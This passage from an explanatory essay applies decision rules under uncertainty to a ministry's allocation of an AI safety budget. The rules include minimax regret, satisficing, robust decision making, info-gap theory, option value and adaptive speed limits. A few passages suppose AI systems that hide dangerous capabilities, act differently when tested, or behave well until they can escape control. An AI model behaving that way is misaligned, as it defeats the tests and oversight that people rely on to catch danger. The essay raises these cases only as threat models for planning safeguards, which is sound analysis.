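where *I* is the income that an act brings and the maximum runs over all available acts *f*′. Savage disliked the word "regret" for this quantity because he found it emotional, but the word has stuck. In the ministry's case, regret is an option's risk minus the lowest risk in that column. The split has regrets of 2, 1 and 5 percentage points. Its largest regret, 5, is the smallest of the four, so the ministry divides the money.

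Satisficing means settling for what is good enough. The ministry sets a limit, counts the states in which each option stays at or below it, and picks the option with the highest count. If the limit is 12 percent, evaluation meets it in two states and the others in only one.

| Option | Expected risk | Worst risk | Largest regret | States at or below 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 11.6 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
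| Alignment research | 8.0 | 36 | 11 | 1 |
| Compute governance | 11.1 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Even split | 8.3 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Wald and Savage also allow choosing at random. If the ministry picked the split with probability two thirds and compute governance with probability one third, its largest expected regret would fall from 5 to about 3.3 points. Few finance ministers could defend choosing a safety budget at random, so this comparison covers only the four options without randomization.

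### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Satisficing is central to robust decision making, a method that analysts at RAND have developed since the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper trace the method to their work on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Meanwhile, their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could help the military prepare for future wars rather than past ones. In all three cases, analysts had models but no trustworthy forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

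The method works in a loop:

1. People propose a plan, list the quantities they are unsure about and decide what would count as failure.
2. A computer model calculates how the plan turns out under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those quantities. None of the combinations serves as the forecast.
3. Statistical software looks for a short description of the combinations in which the plan fails.
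4. People change the plan to deal with those failures, and the loop starts again.

The ministry's example takes only a few lines of algebra. The chance that research succeeds and the chance that danger shows in tests if research is too slow each range from 0 to 100 percent. Each pair of values is one scenario, and an option's risk in that scenario is the average of its three entries in the table, weighted by those chances. The split's risk is at or below 12 percent in 47 percent of the scenarios, compared with 37 percent for alignment research, 32 percent for compute governance and 30 percent for evaluation.

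Evaluation ranked first when the ministry counted three states and ranks last now, although the limit and the table are the same. In the state where danger shows in tests, evaluation's risk is exactly 12 percent, which leaves no margin, so a modest chance of hidden danger often pushes it over the limit.

In the run, the split always stays within the limit when research has at least a 72 percent chance of success. If the chance is 50 percent, it stays within the limit only if tests would reveal the danger at least 65 percent of the time. The ministry could move part of the money to tests designed for systems that conceal what they can do, then estimate the new risks and repeat the calculation. It could also hold some money back until it knows more.

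The ministry could not have learned from a ranking alone which belief its plan depends on, and advisers who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on how to fix the weak point. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend the method when prediction-based analysis is not enough. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

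Robust decision making still needs a model that connects actions to results. Climate analysts can draw on physics and long records, but in AI safety the link between spending and risk is largely a matter of judgment, as it is in Jones's model. Running a doubtful model ten thousand times does not make it more accurate, though analysts can run several rival models to at least see whether a plan depends on one of them. The method also works best when there are many options to combine and improve, so it suits a £100 million budget that can be divided and timed in many ways better than a choice between three fixed proposals.

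Under info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, a planner starts from a single best estimate, works out how wrong it could be before each plan misses its target, and chooses the plan that allows the largest error. Suppose the ministry's best estimate is that research has an 80 percent chance of success, with the rest divided equally between the other two states, and its target is an expected risk of no more than 12 percent. The split meets the target until the chance of success falls to about 58 percent. Alignment research stops meeting it at 64 percent, compute governance at 71 and evaluation at 78, so the ministry would choose the split.

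Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method searches only near one estimate, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. If research had a 20 percent chance of success, compute governance would have the lowest risk, but a search that starts at 80 percent and stops at 58 would not reach that case. Defenders answer that a poor estimate may be the best one available, and that it helps to know how much error a plan can tolerate. That is reasonable when the advisers think their estimate is roughly right, but knowing the tolerable error helps much less when their estimates differ a thousandfold, as they do for the overall risk from AI.

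### Weaknesses of each rule

The option with the best expected value can change with small differences in the probabilities. If the two bad states are equally likely, alignment research is the best choice only when the probability of success is above about 76 percent. The split is best between one third and 76 percent, and compute governance is best below one third. Few advisers could say with confidence whether the right figure is 80 percent or 75. Near the boundary, however, the two options have almost the same expected risk, so choosing the wrong one matters little.

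Under maximin, only the worst entry in each row matters, so the ministry would still choose compute governance if its other two risks rose from 9 and 14 percent to 24 percent each.

Savage uses a ladder example to show that maximin can make evidence worthless. Suppose the owner of a ladder suspects it is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit whether or not it was sound. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Under maximin, the owner should replace it, because the worst result is then −1 rather than −10. Now suppose the owner can test the ladder for free. If the test could ever pass a defective ladder, relying on it has a worst case of −10, so the owner should replace the ladder regardless of the result. Even a perfect test would only match the −1 that replacing the ladder already guarantees.

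The same happens in the ministry's table. If the ministry could learn the true state before spending anything, it could pick the best option for each state and face a risk of 3, 12 or 25 percent. The worst case would still be 25 percent, the same as if it chose compute governance without knowing the state, so under maximin the knowledge has no value. Maximin is therefore a poor rule for judging a testing institute, whose main product is information.

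Worst-case reasoning can also give up a lot for a tiny gain. In another of Savage's examples, a statistician estimates a proportion from a sample of 100,000. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error beats the ordinary one by only 0.64 percent, and only when the true proportion is close to one half. Once the proportion is 4 percentage points away from one half, the ordinary estimate is better, and its advantage grows as the proportion moves further away.

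Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies similar caution to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Worley expects its arrival to end in either great success or existential catastrophe, with little in between. Trusting an alignment method that fails would then be far worse than rejecting one that would have worked, so Worley argues that researchers should accept rejecting more good methods to avoid trusting a bad one. Worley applies the same reasoning to philosophical assumptions. For example, designers should not assume that moral facts exist for an AI system to discover, because if they don't, a system built on that assumption could override what people want.

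The argument holds only if rejecting a good method does little harm. Worley treats that harm as a delay in getting safe AGI. But if other developers continue in the meantime, the rejected method might have prevented a catastrophe. In the ministry's table, choosing compute governance over alignment research raises the risk from 3 to 9 percent if the research would have succeeded. Worley's caution is more convincing as a standard for when a system is safe to release than as a rule for which research to fund.

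Minimax regret avoids some of maximin's problems. In the ladder case, the owner's regret from throwing away a sound ladder is 2, and a good test can reduce it, so testing has value. But regret depends on which options are listed. Suppose a lobbyist proposes a drastic scheme with risks of 60, 60 and 20 percent in the three states. Only somebody more than 90 percent sure that the danger is hidden would choose it. But 20 percent is now the lowest risk in the hidden-danger state, so the split's regret there rises from 5 to 10 points. Compute governance's largest regret stays at 6, so adding the scheme changes the choice from the split to compute governance.

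The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can change which of the others minimax regret selects. Savage compares this to a customer who, on hearing that the butcher has geese, asks for a duck instead of a chicken. He concedes that no rule with this property can identify the best act, and defends minimax regret only as an occasional rule of thumb. Maximin does not have this defect, since adding an option does not change the others' worst cases. Under minimax regret, anyone who can add an option to the ministry's list has some influence over the result, even if the option has no chance of winning.

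Minimax regret can also lead people to disregard strong evidence. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet that American cars will have given up the internal combustion engine by 1970. Under the rule, a person offered this bet should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, even though Savage expected his readers to be confident that the engine would survive.

He thought the rule was acceptable mainly when the largest regret was small compared with the losses the alternatives could cause. The ministry's case meets that condition only in part. The split's largest regret of 5 points is well below alignment research's 11 and evaluation's 15, but only slightly below compute governance's 6, and a 5-point increase in the chance of catastrophe is not small.

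The option that satisficing selects depends on the limit. A limit of 4 percent selects alignment research. Evaluation wins alone only for limits from 12 percent to just below 13. At 13 percent it ties with the split, at 14 compute governance joins them, and at 20 all four options tie. From 25 percent to just below 30, compute governance wins alone because only it meets the limit in every state. Someone who knows the table can therefore get almost any result by proposing the right limit, so the ministry should set the limit before anyone calculates the risks. Satisficing also ignores how far an option exceeds the limit. Evaluation wins at 12 percent even though its risk is 40 percent when the danger is hidden, the highest risk in the table.

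A limit can be more useful as a first filter. Wald notes that it may be desirable to cap the probability of some errors when they differ completely in kind, such as when one mistake kills people and another only loses money. The ministry could rule out any option whose risk exceeds 30 percent in any state, then choose the remaining option with the lowest expected risk. That would be the split, at 8.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for compute governance. The level of the cap is still a judgment, and a cap of 36 percent would let alignment research back in, where it would have the lowest expected risk.

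### Who lists the states

All four rules take the list of states as given. Suppose an adviser points out that somebody might build a dangerous system on chips outside the monitoring scheme. In this new state the risk is 30 percent with evaluation, 45 percent with compute governance, 32 percent with the split and 20 percent with alignment research, whose published methods might still help. Compute governance now has the highest worst-case risk, and maximin selects the split, whose worst risk is 32 percent. Minimax regret switches from the split to alignment research, because the split's largest regret is now 12 points, compared with 11 for research.

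Expected value is less sensitive to the addition of an unlikely state. If the advisers give the new state a probability of 1 percent and lower the chance that research succeeds by one percentage point, alignment research still ranks first. Rules without probabilities cannot give a state less weight for being unlikely, so the ministry must either leave it out or count it as fully as any other. Deciding which states are too far-fetched to include then largely replaces estimating their probabilities, and usually gets less scrutiny.

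The level of detail also matters, since evaluation fell from first place to last in the larger set of scenarios. Robust decision making reduces this problem by searching many combinations, but it varies only the quantities that people thought to include. If a ministry let one of the three interested groups draw up the list of states, that group's proposal would be much more likely to be chosen. Asking each group to describe the states in which its own plan fails would help guard against this and take little effort.

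### Whether the rules only hide the probabilities

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that guide choices, object that people still rely on probabilities when they decline to state them. Savage argues that a person's choices already imply probabilities if the person can consistently rank all possible acts by preference and obeys the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, states in which two options do equally well should not affect the choice between them. Wald found that, under fairly general conditions, a maximin choice is also the best choice on average for some set of probabilities, which he calls the least favourable. For the ministry, these probabilities amount to certainty that the danger is hidden.

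The beliefs behind the other choices can be worked out in the same way:

- Evaluation has the lowest expected risk only if the state in which danger shows in tests has a probability above 75 percent.
- If that state has a probability of 10 percent, compute governance is best only when hidden danger has a probability above 41 percent.
- The split is best for many combinations, such as 50 percent for successful research and 25 percent for each of the other states.

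A minister who chooses evaluation because of the 12 percent limit is therefore acting as if very confident that tests will reveal the danger. Without that confidence, the choice looks like a mistake. Counting scenarios also weights them implicitly, by treating them as equally important. When the lobbyist's useless scheme moves the choice from the split to compute governance, the implied beliefs about hidden danger change without any new evidence.

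One reply draws on ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown numbers. Many people offered a prize for drawing red would choose the first urn, and they would choose it again if the prize were for black. No single probability explains both choices, because the first suggests they think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and the second suggests they think it has more. If such preferences are reasonable, a person can have beliefs that no single set of probabilities describes.

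A Bayesian can call the pair of choices an error, because tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on would give an even chance of winning with either urn. The ministry cannot remove its uncertainty this way, because all four of its options are riskiest when the danger is hidden, and choosing among them at random would still leave the risk higher in that state.

Another reply is to use imprecise probabilities, which describe a belief by a range or a set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the advisers agree only that research has between a 50 and a 90 percent chance of success, with the rest divided equally between the other states. Throughout that range, the split has a lower expected risk than either evaluation or compute governance, so the ministry can drop those two of its four options without settling the argument. Alignment research is better than the split only in the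 upper part of the range. If the ministry is also averse to ambiguity, it can judge each option by its highest expected risk within the range, which is 13.25 percent for the split and 15.5 percent for alignment research.

This seems the strongest answer to the Bayesian objection because it uses only what the advisers know. But somebody still has to set the ends of the range. If the lower end fell below one third, compute governance would again be a possible choice, and the cautious version of the rule would select it. Advisers can therefore disagree about two numbers instead of one, though they often find it easier to agree on a range than on a single value.

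Savage admitted in the first edition that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many personal probabilities, and that he might sometimes prefer a guaranteed small regret to relying on his own uncertain estimate. In his new preface to the Dover edition, however, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and called personal probability the best key yet known to applying probability.

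In a ministry, the disagreement about probabilities is usually between people. Savage adapted minimax regret to groups whose members want the same outcome, as jurors are supposed to, but hold different probabilities. Each member calculates how far each option falls short of the one that member thinks best, and the group picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose an optimist's probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent, and a pessimist's are 20, 10 and 70 percent. The optimist prefers alignment research and rates the split 0.3 points worse, while the pessimist prefers compute governance and rates the split 2.6 points worse. At least one of them would rate any other option at least 3.1 points below their favorite, so the group picks the split.

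Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", since one pessimist has as much influence as ninety-nine optimists. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the pessimist claimed to be certain that the danger is hidden, the split's apparent loss would rise to 5 points and the group would choose compute governance instead. The group would also have to decide whose opinions are reasonable enough to include, much as it has to decide which states belong on the list.

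The split does well under several of these methods, but only because the example gives it a lower risk than the average of the three investments. If it had the average risks (about 6.7, 15.3 and 33.7 percent), compute governance would rank first under minimax regret and the cautious rule with a range of probabilities, while alignment research would rank first under info-gap theory and in the count of scenarios. The ministry would therefore learn more from finding out whether testing, research and chip controls make one another more effective, and how quickly the returns to each diminish, than from deciding which rule is best.

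## Flexibility: the value of keeping choices open

Each decision rule in the ministry's example picks an option once, but a ministry can spend part of its £100 million now and decide about the rest when it knows more. Economists have studied the value of this flexibility since the 1970s, first for land and factories and recently for AI. Whether it favours waiting or acting depends on whether the spending or the damage is irreversible, and on what the ministry can expect to learn in the meantime.

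### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness area that nobody could restore afterwards. As Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) summarise the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, people have a reason to put off an irreversible step when its benefits are uncertain and they can expect to learn more, even if waiting has disadvantages. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result, also in 1974.

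In an invented example, a reservoir in a wild valley would bring 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. If the valley is left wild, it is worth 8 units in the first period and either 2 or 16 in the second, with equal probability, for an average of 9.

Building now brings 20. If the society waits and then decides on the average alone, it gets 8 in the first period and builds in the second, because 10 is more than 9. Its total is 18, which is less than building now brings. If it learns the valley's true value before the second period, it keeps the valley if it is worth 16 and builds if it is worth 2. Its expected total is then 8 + (16 + 10)/2 = 21, so waiting is better than building now. The difference of 3 between 18 and 21 is the option value, the gain from being able to decide later with better information.

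Each premise of the argument matters:

- The step must be irreversible. If the society could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, it should build now and restore the valley if it proves to be worth 16, for a total of 23.
- The benefits must be uncertain. If the valley were certain to be worth 9, there would be nothing to learn, and building now would be best.
- The information must arrive before the second decision. Otherwise waiting brings only 18.
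- The postponed step must still be possible. If the permit to build expired after the first period, waiting would bring 8 + 9 = 17.

Option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. The society in the example cares only about averages, so it would accept an even chance of 2 or 16 as readily as a certain 9. Risk aversion could give it a separate reason for caution. Delay alone has no option value. If a ministry postpones its decision for a year while nobody runs tests or funds research, it gives up the benefits of acting sooner and learns nothing.

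### When the prospect of learning argues for less caution

The valley involves an all-or-nothing choice, but many decisions are matters of degree, such as how much pollution to allow. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition that covers these. A person chooses an amount *x*₁ now, receives some information, and then makes a second choice. Let *ξ* be the person's beliefs after the information arrives, and *J*(*x*₁, *ξ*) the best result they can then expect. The slope *J*′ is how much one more unit of *x*₁ adds to that result.

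Better information never raises the best *x*₁ if *J*′ is concave in *ξ*, and never lowers it if *J*′ is convex in *ξ*.

To see why in the valley example, let *x*₁ be the share of the valley that the society builds on in the first period. If the society learns nothing and still expects the valley to be worth 9 in the second period, it would build then anyway, so building early does not change the later result and *J*′ is 0. If it learns the valley's value, *J*′ is 0 when that value is 2 and −6 when it is 16, an average of −3. Information lowers the average *J*′ whenever *J*′ is concave, and here the drop of 3 equals the option value. If *J*′ were convex, information would raise the average and encourage more of the irreversible action.

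Expecting to learn more about a risk can lead people to take less precaution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, with greenhouse gases in mind. They found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save for it. For the utility function that Growiec and Prettner use, prudence is (*θ* + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is *θ*/*c*, so the condition holds only when *θ* is below 1. At Growiec and Prettner's preferred value of 1.5, people who expect to learn more would cut back less today because they count on adjusting better later.

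Narain and colleagues reply that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may hold even when the conditions are not met. They regard the cases where the effect itself fails as rather special and probably unimportant in practice. However, *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary over time. In the standard utility function, a high *θ* also describes that reluctance.

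The dispute matters most to a government deciding how fast AI should develop, a choice that is a matter of degree and affects everyone's consumption. A ministry is much closer to the all-or-nothing case if it chooses between a few fixed options and considers only expected risk.

### Sunk money and lasting damage

Firms also make choices they cannot reverse. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that they usually cannot recover their investment but can often postpone it until they know more about prices and costs. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to learn first, so it should demand a higher return than it would if it could sell the factory for what it paid. This approach is called real options, because the chance to invest resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

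Irreversibility gives governments reasons both to delay spending on safeguards and to act early. If a government pays for monitoring mechanisms in chips and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it cannot get the money back. But if the danger is real and the harm irreversible, waiting may be a mistake that nobody can correct.

Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and would fully prevent a harm of size *L*. The danger is real with probability *p*, and waiting a year would settle whether it is. If it is real, the harm happens during that year with probability *h*. Waiting saves the cost of the safeguard when the alarm is false, so acting now is better if

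*p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If *p* is 10 percent and *c* is £100 million (about $134 million), waiting saves about $121 million on average. For a cyberattack that costs $1 billion to repair, waiting is better even if the attack is certain to come within the year when the danger is real, because the expected loss is only $100 million. For human extinction, the loss of 330 million American lives alone comes to $2,310 trillion at Shulman and Thornley's low figure of $7 million each, so acting now is better if *h* is above about one in two million.

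Climate economists disagreed about which consideration was stronger because both apply to greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but money spent on replacing power stations early can't be recovered either. The answer depends largely on whether a government that received bad news could make up for past emissions by cutting harder later. If it could, today's emissions leave its choices open, the power stations are the main irreversible investment, and the prospect of learning more is a reason to spend less on them now. If the bad news were that an ice sheet had begun an unstoppable collapse, later cuts would come too late, and the prospect of learning more would be a reason to cut emissions early.

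If the ministry spends £100 million on the wrong safeguard against extinction, it can no longer spend that money on a different one, and this loss matters much more than the money itself. The value of both safeguards is measured in the same unit, the chance of catastrophe.

### What waiting is worth to the ministry

With an 80 percent chance that research succeeds, the ministry's best commitment today is alignment research, at an expected risk of 8.0 percent. If the ministry could learn the true state first and choose the best option for it, the expected risk would be

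0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 25 = 6.1 percent.

Learning would therefore reduce risk by 1.9 percentage points if it removed all doubt. Real tests and studies would leave some doubt, so 1.9 points is an upper limit. Waiting is worthwhile only if it adds less risk than learning removes.

Information has value only where it would change the decision, so none of the gain comes from the most likely state, where the ministry would fund alignment research anyway. When tests would reveal the danger, switching to evaluation lowers the risk from 20 to 12 percent, which adds 0.8 points to the average gain. When the danger is hidden, switching to compute governance lowers the risk from 36 to 25 percent, which adds 1.1 points.

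Advisers with very different beliefs can reach similar conclusions about waiting. The next table splits the remaining probability equally between the two states in which research is too slow.

| Chance that research succeeds | Best commitment now | Risk if the ministry commits now | Risk if it learns first | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Alignment research | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Even split | 13.25 | 10.75 | 2.5 |
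| 20% | Compute governance | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 |

Someone who puts the chance of success at 80 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent would fund different things today, but they place almost the same value on learning more. That value peaks at about 2.7 points, when the chance of success is one third. Any delay that adds more risk than this is a mistake for both of them, and for anyone else, whatever chance of success they assume.

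The hazard added by waiting depends on when the danger comes and how well the safeguard works. Suppose a quarter of the hazard falls in the first half of the climb in capability, as in Gan's main scenario, and the ministry has no safeguard until it learns the truth at the halfway point. A safeguard that halves the hazard from then on would leave 62.5 percent of the total, a quarter more than the 50 percent left if it had been in place from the start. Raising the 6.1 percent by a quarter gives about 7.6 percent, still below 8.0, so waiting is narrowly better.

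If the safeguard removes three quarters of the hazard, the same delay leaves about 44 percent of the hazard instead of 25. That raises the risk by three quarters, to about 10.7 percent, so the ministry should commit at once. Waiting and committing at once are equally good when the safeguard removes about 55 percent of the hazard. The better the available safeguards, the more risk waiting adds, even if the ministry is unsure which of them is best.

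Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by fixing the share of computing power for safety research before knowing how well that research works. Among the constant shares Gan tried, the loss was small unless safety work also made AI systems more capable (capability spillover). With spillover, the same share can impose a very different burden, so knowing about spillover changes which rules are feasible for the regulator. A funder could therefore commit early to an overall level of safety research but wait for evidence before committing to the projects most likely to speed up AI development.

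The ministry can also commit part of the money now and hold the rest back. The first pounds in a new programme usually do the most good, which is a reason to start several programmes at a modest size. If risk instead fell in exact proportion to spending, there would be no reason to split the money, because if one pound were better spent now, or later, the same would be true of every pound.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

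A government that sets the pace of AI development faces the same choice on a larger scale. Three economic models of that choice lead to different recommendations, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden flaw, which would show itself in a disaster at some unknown date. After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology might be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster comes, people become more confident that there is no flaw. In terms of odds, the rule is

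odds of a flaw after *t* years = initial odds × e^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if the flaw exists. A sector should adopt the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability of a flaw, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the loss is the value of all the consequences of being stuck.

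In their example, the initial probability of a flaw is 20 percent, a flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half of the sectors could not switch back. The probability of a flaw falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, adoption should be complete after about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60.

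In this model, a technology that improves faster spreads more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's power, so a flaw in a fast-improving technology does more harm. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly reduces them. With these numbers, the first sectors to switch under the adoption rule do so after about 9 years if the new technology improves quickly and about 18 if it improves slowly. The fast-improving technology starts spreading earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but it finishes later because the most exposed sectors have more to lose.

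The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning. Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Their dates are illustrative. If a flaw took two years on average to appear instead of 20, the odds that one exists would fall ten times as fast.

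For simplicity, they treat learning as independent of use, arguing that people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit *b* per unit of adoption in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm after the first period equals the share of the economy that used AI, so without use there is no discovery.

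Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, a planner should reject AI if the probability of harm is above 25 percent. Now suppose the planner puts that probability at 28 percent but can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period, since 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. With probability 72 percent, AI is harmless and brings another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65 today. Because this exceeds the expected loss, the planner should adopt AI everywhere to learn whether it is harmful.

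If the planner cannot withdraw AI once a sector has adopted it, the trial should be smaller, even with the same payoffs. The planner at 28 percent should begin with about 42 percent of the economy, and a planner at 30 percent should not begin at all. A more optimistic planner at 20 percent, who would adopt AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, should begin with about 69 percent of the economy.

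Gans compares first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm on average.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| By waiting | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

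The right assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory study works well when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as with medicines and building materials. Gans argues that it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and change behaviour only after millions of people use it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments over a pause, so that harms appear while people can still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

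The argument for learning through use is weak when the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control. In Gans's model, "irreversible" means that a society cannot stop using AI and so keeps suffering a finite harm, but there is always a second period in which someone can use what was learned. If the evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself, nobody is left to learn from it. Use can still reveal such a danger if milder failures come first, but a system that behaves well until it can escape control would give no such warning. People have to learn about those dangers from tests and research in restricted settings, and a delay is worth more if somebody funds that work.

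*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both scaling up a technology and the passage of time. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up, and it cannot scale back down later. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm than society does or gains more from success.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. That level becomes the cap for the current period, and the regulator sets the next cap based on new evidence. For example, it might cap a developer at level 10 this year, then raise the cap to 15 next year unless tests find something worrying.

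Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. A firm that goes up to the cap does what the regulator would have done, while one that stays below it must have a reason, usually that it might learn something bad later. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, society would also want to avoid any risk that makes the firm hold back.

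The adaptive speed limit also remains credible over time. A regulator may be tempted to abandon many policies that looked good at the outset, for instance because a firm slows down to win softer rules, or because the technology has grown so far that strict rules no longer seem worthwhile. Among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace midway, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

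The guarantee holds despite the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful and a measure of what society stands to gain or lose. Advisers who disagree about these would set different caps. The regulator also needs a way to measure scale and stop a firm that exceeds the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo connect speed limits to safety research by extending the model to a technology that can change from dangerous to safe as people develop remedies, which are harder to find at larger scales. Slower growth then gives society time to develop remedies as well as to learn about the danger.

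### Plans that change on a signal

Water managers have a practical method for decisions like these. A dyke can take decades to plan and build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed adaptive pathways planning, which replaces a single long-term plan with a set of possible sequences:

1. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. Raising a dyke, for instance, might be enough for half a metre of sea-level rise.
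2. They draw a map of the measures that could follow, which looks like a railway map and makes it clear which later routes each first step would close.
3. They choose a first step, along with cheap measures that keep important routes open, such as reserving land for a wider dyke.
4. They agree on what to watch and on triggers, the observable events that will start a review or an action.

The ministry could plan in the same way. It might spend £60 million on a modest start in all three areas and keep £40 million in reserve. If tests began to catch dangerous tendencies reliably, the reserve would go to the testing institute. If researchers found that AI systems behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested, the money would go to chip monitoring instead.

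A trigger has to come early enough for the safeguard it sets off to be ready in time. Lead time is the time between paying for a safeguard and being able to use it. If chip monitoring needs three years and the trigger is likely to come only two years before systems become dangerous, the scheme is likely to be a year late. The ministry can look for an earlier sign or shorten the lead time by drafting the law and training inspectors now. This preparation works like a financial option, because the ministry pays a small amount today so that it can still choose a large programme later. In the ministry's example, learning is worth 1.9 points, of which 1.1 come from being able to switch from alignment research to compute governance when the danger is hidden. The preparation could therefore add at most 1.1 points.

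Some alternatives disappear unless someone funds them. Gans worries that developers concentrate on a few AI designs, so that if the leading one proves harmful, regulators may have no safer alternative. He compares this with nuclear power, where early military priorities favoured some reactor designs over others that might have been safer and more efficient. Research grants for neglected designs would give a later government more choices, though some would never be used.

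Adaptive planning works best when the warning is visible and gradual. Engineers can measure the sea level every year, but a dangerous tendency that AI systems conceal may never set off a trigger. The ministry therefore cannot postpone all its defences against hidden dangers. Even a clear signal helps only if the people in charge respond in time.

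## Whether later decisions will come in time

A ministry that divides its £100 million evenly and never revisits the decision is relying on robustness. A ministry that holds some of the money back is relying on a later decision, which may come too late or never come at all. Flexible spending lowers the risk only if four premises hold:

1. A warning comes before the harm, early enough to be useful.
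2. Somebody recognises it as a warning.
3. The means to respond already exist or can be ready in time.
4. Somebody with the authority to respond does so.

A robust choice needs none of these, but it is only as good as the list of states the planners considered, and it can go out of date.

### What weak premises cost

In the ministry's example, learning the true state before choosing lowers the risk by 1.9 percentage points. Suppose a recognisable warning comes in time with probability 0.6, and the ministry then acts on it with probability 0.5. The gain shrinks to

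0.6 × 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.57,

or about 0.6 points. Neither probability is especially gloomy, yet 70 percent of the value disappears. Even if each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time.

The table compares two fixed plans with a revisable one. Under the revisable plan, the ministry funds alignment research now and switches to the best option for the true state if all four premises hold. The expected risk uses the earlier probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. The example assumes that switching is instant and free, which favors the revisable plan.

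| Plan | Research succeeds | Research too slow, danger shows in tests | Research too slow, danger hidden | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, fixed | 3 | 20 | 36 | 8.0 |
| Even split, fixed | 5 | 13 | 30 | 8.3 |
| Revisable, premises hold 30% of the time | 3 | 17.6 | 32.7 | 7.4 |
| Revisable, premises hold 90% of the time | 3 | 12.8 | 26.1 | 6.3 |

At 90 percent, the revisable plan beats the even split in every state. At 30 percent, it does worse than the even split in both states where research is too slow, the states that call for a switch. Its expected risk is still lower, but only because these advisers are confident that research will succeed. If they put the chance of success below about 65 percent and divided the remaining probability equally, the even split would have the lower expected risk.

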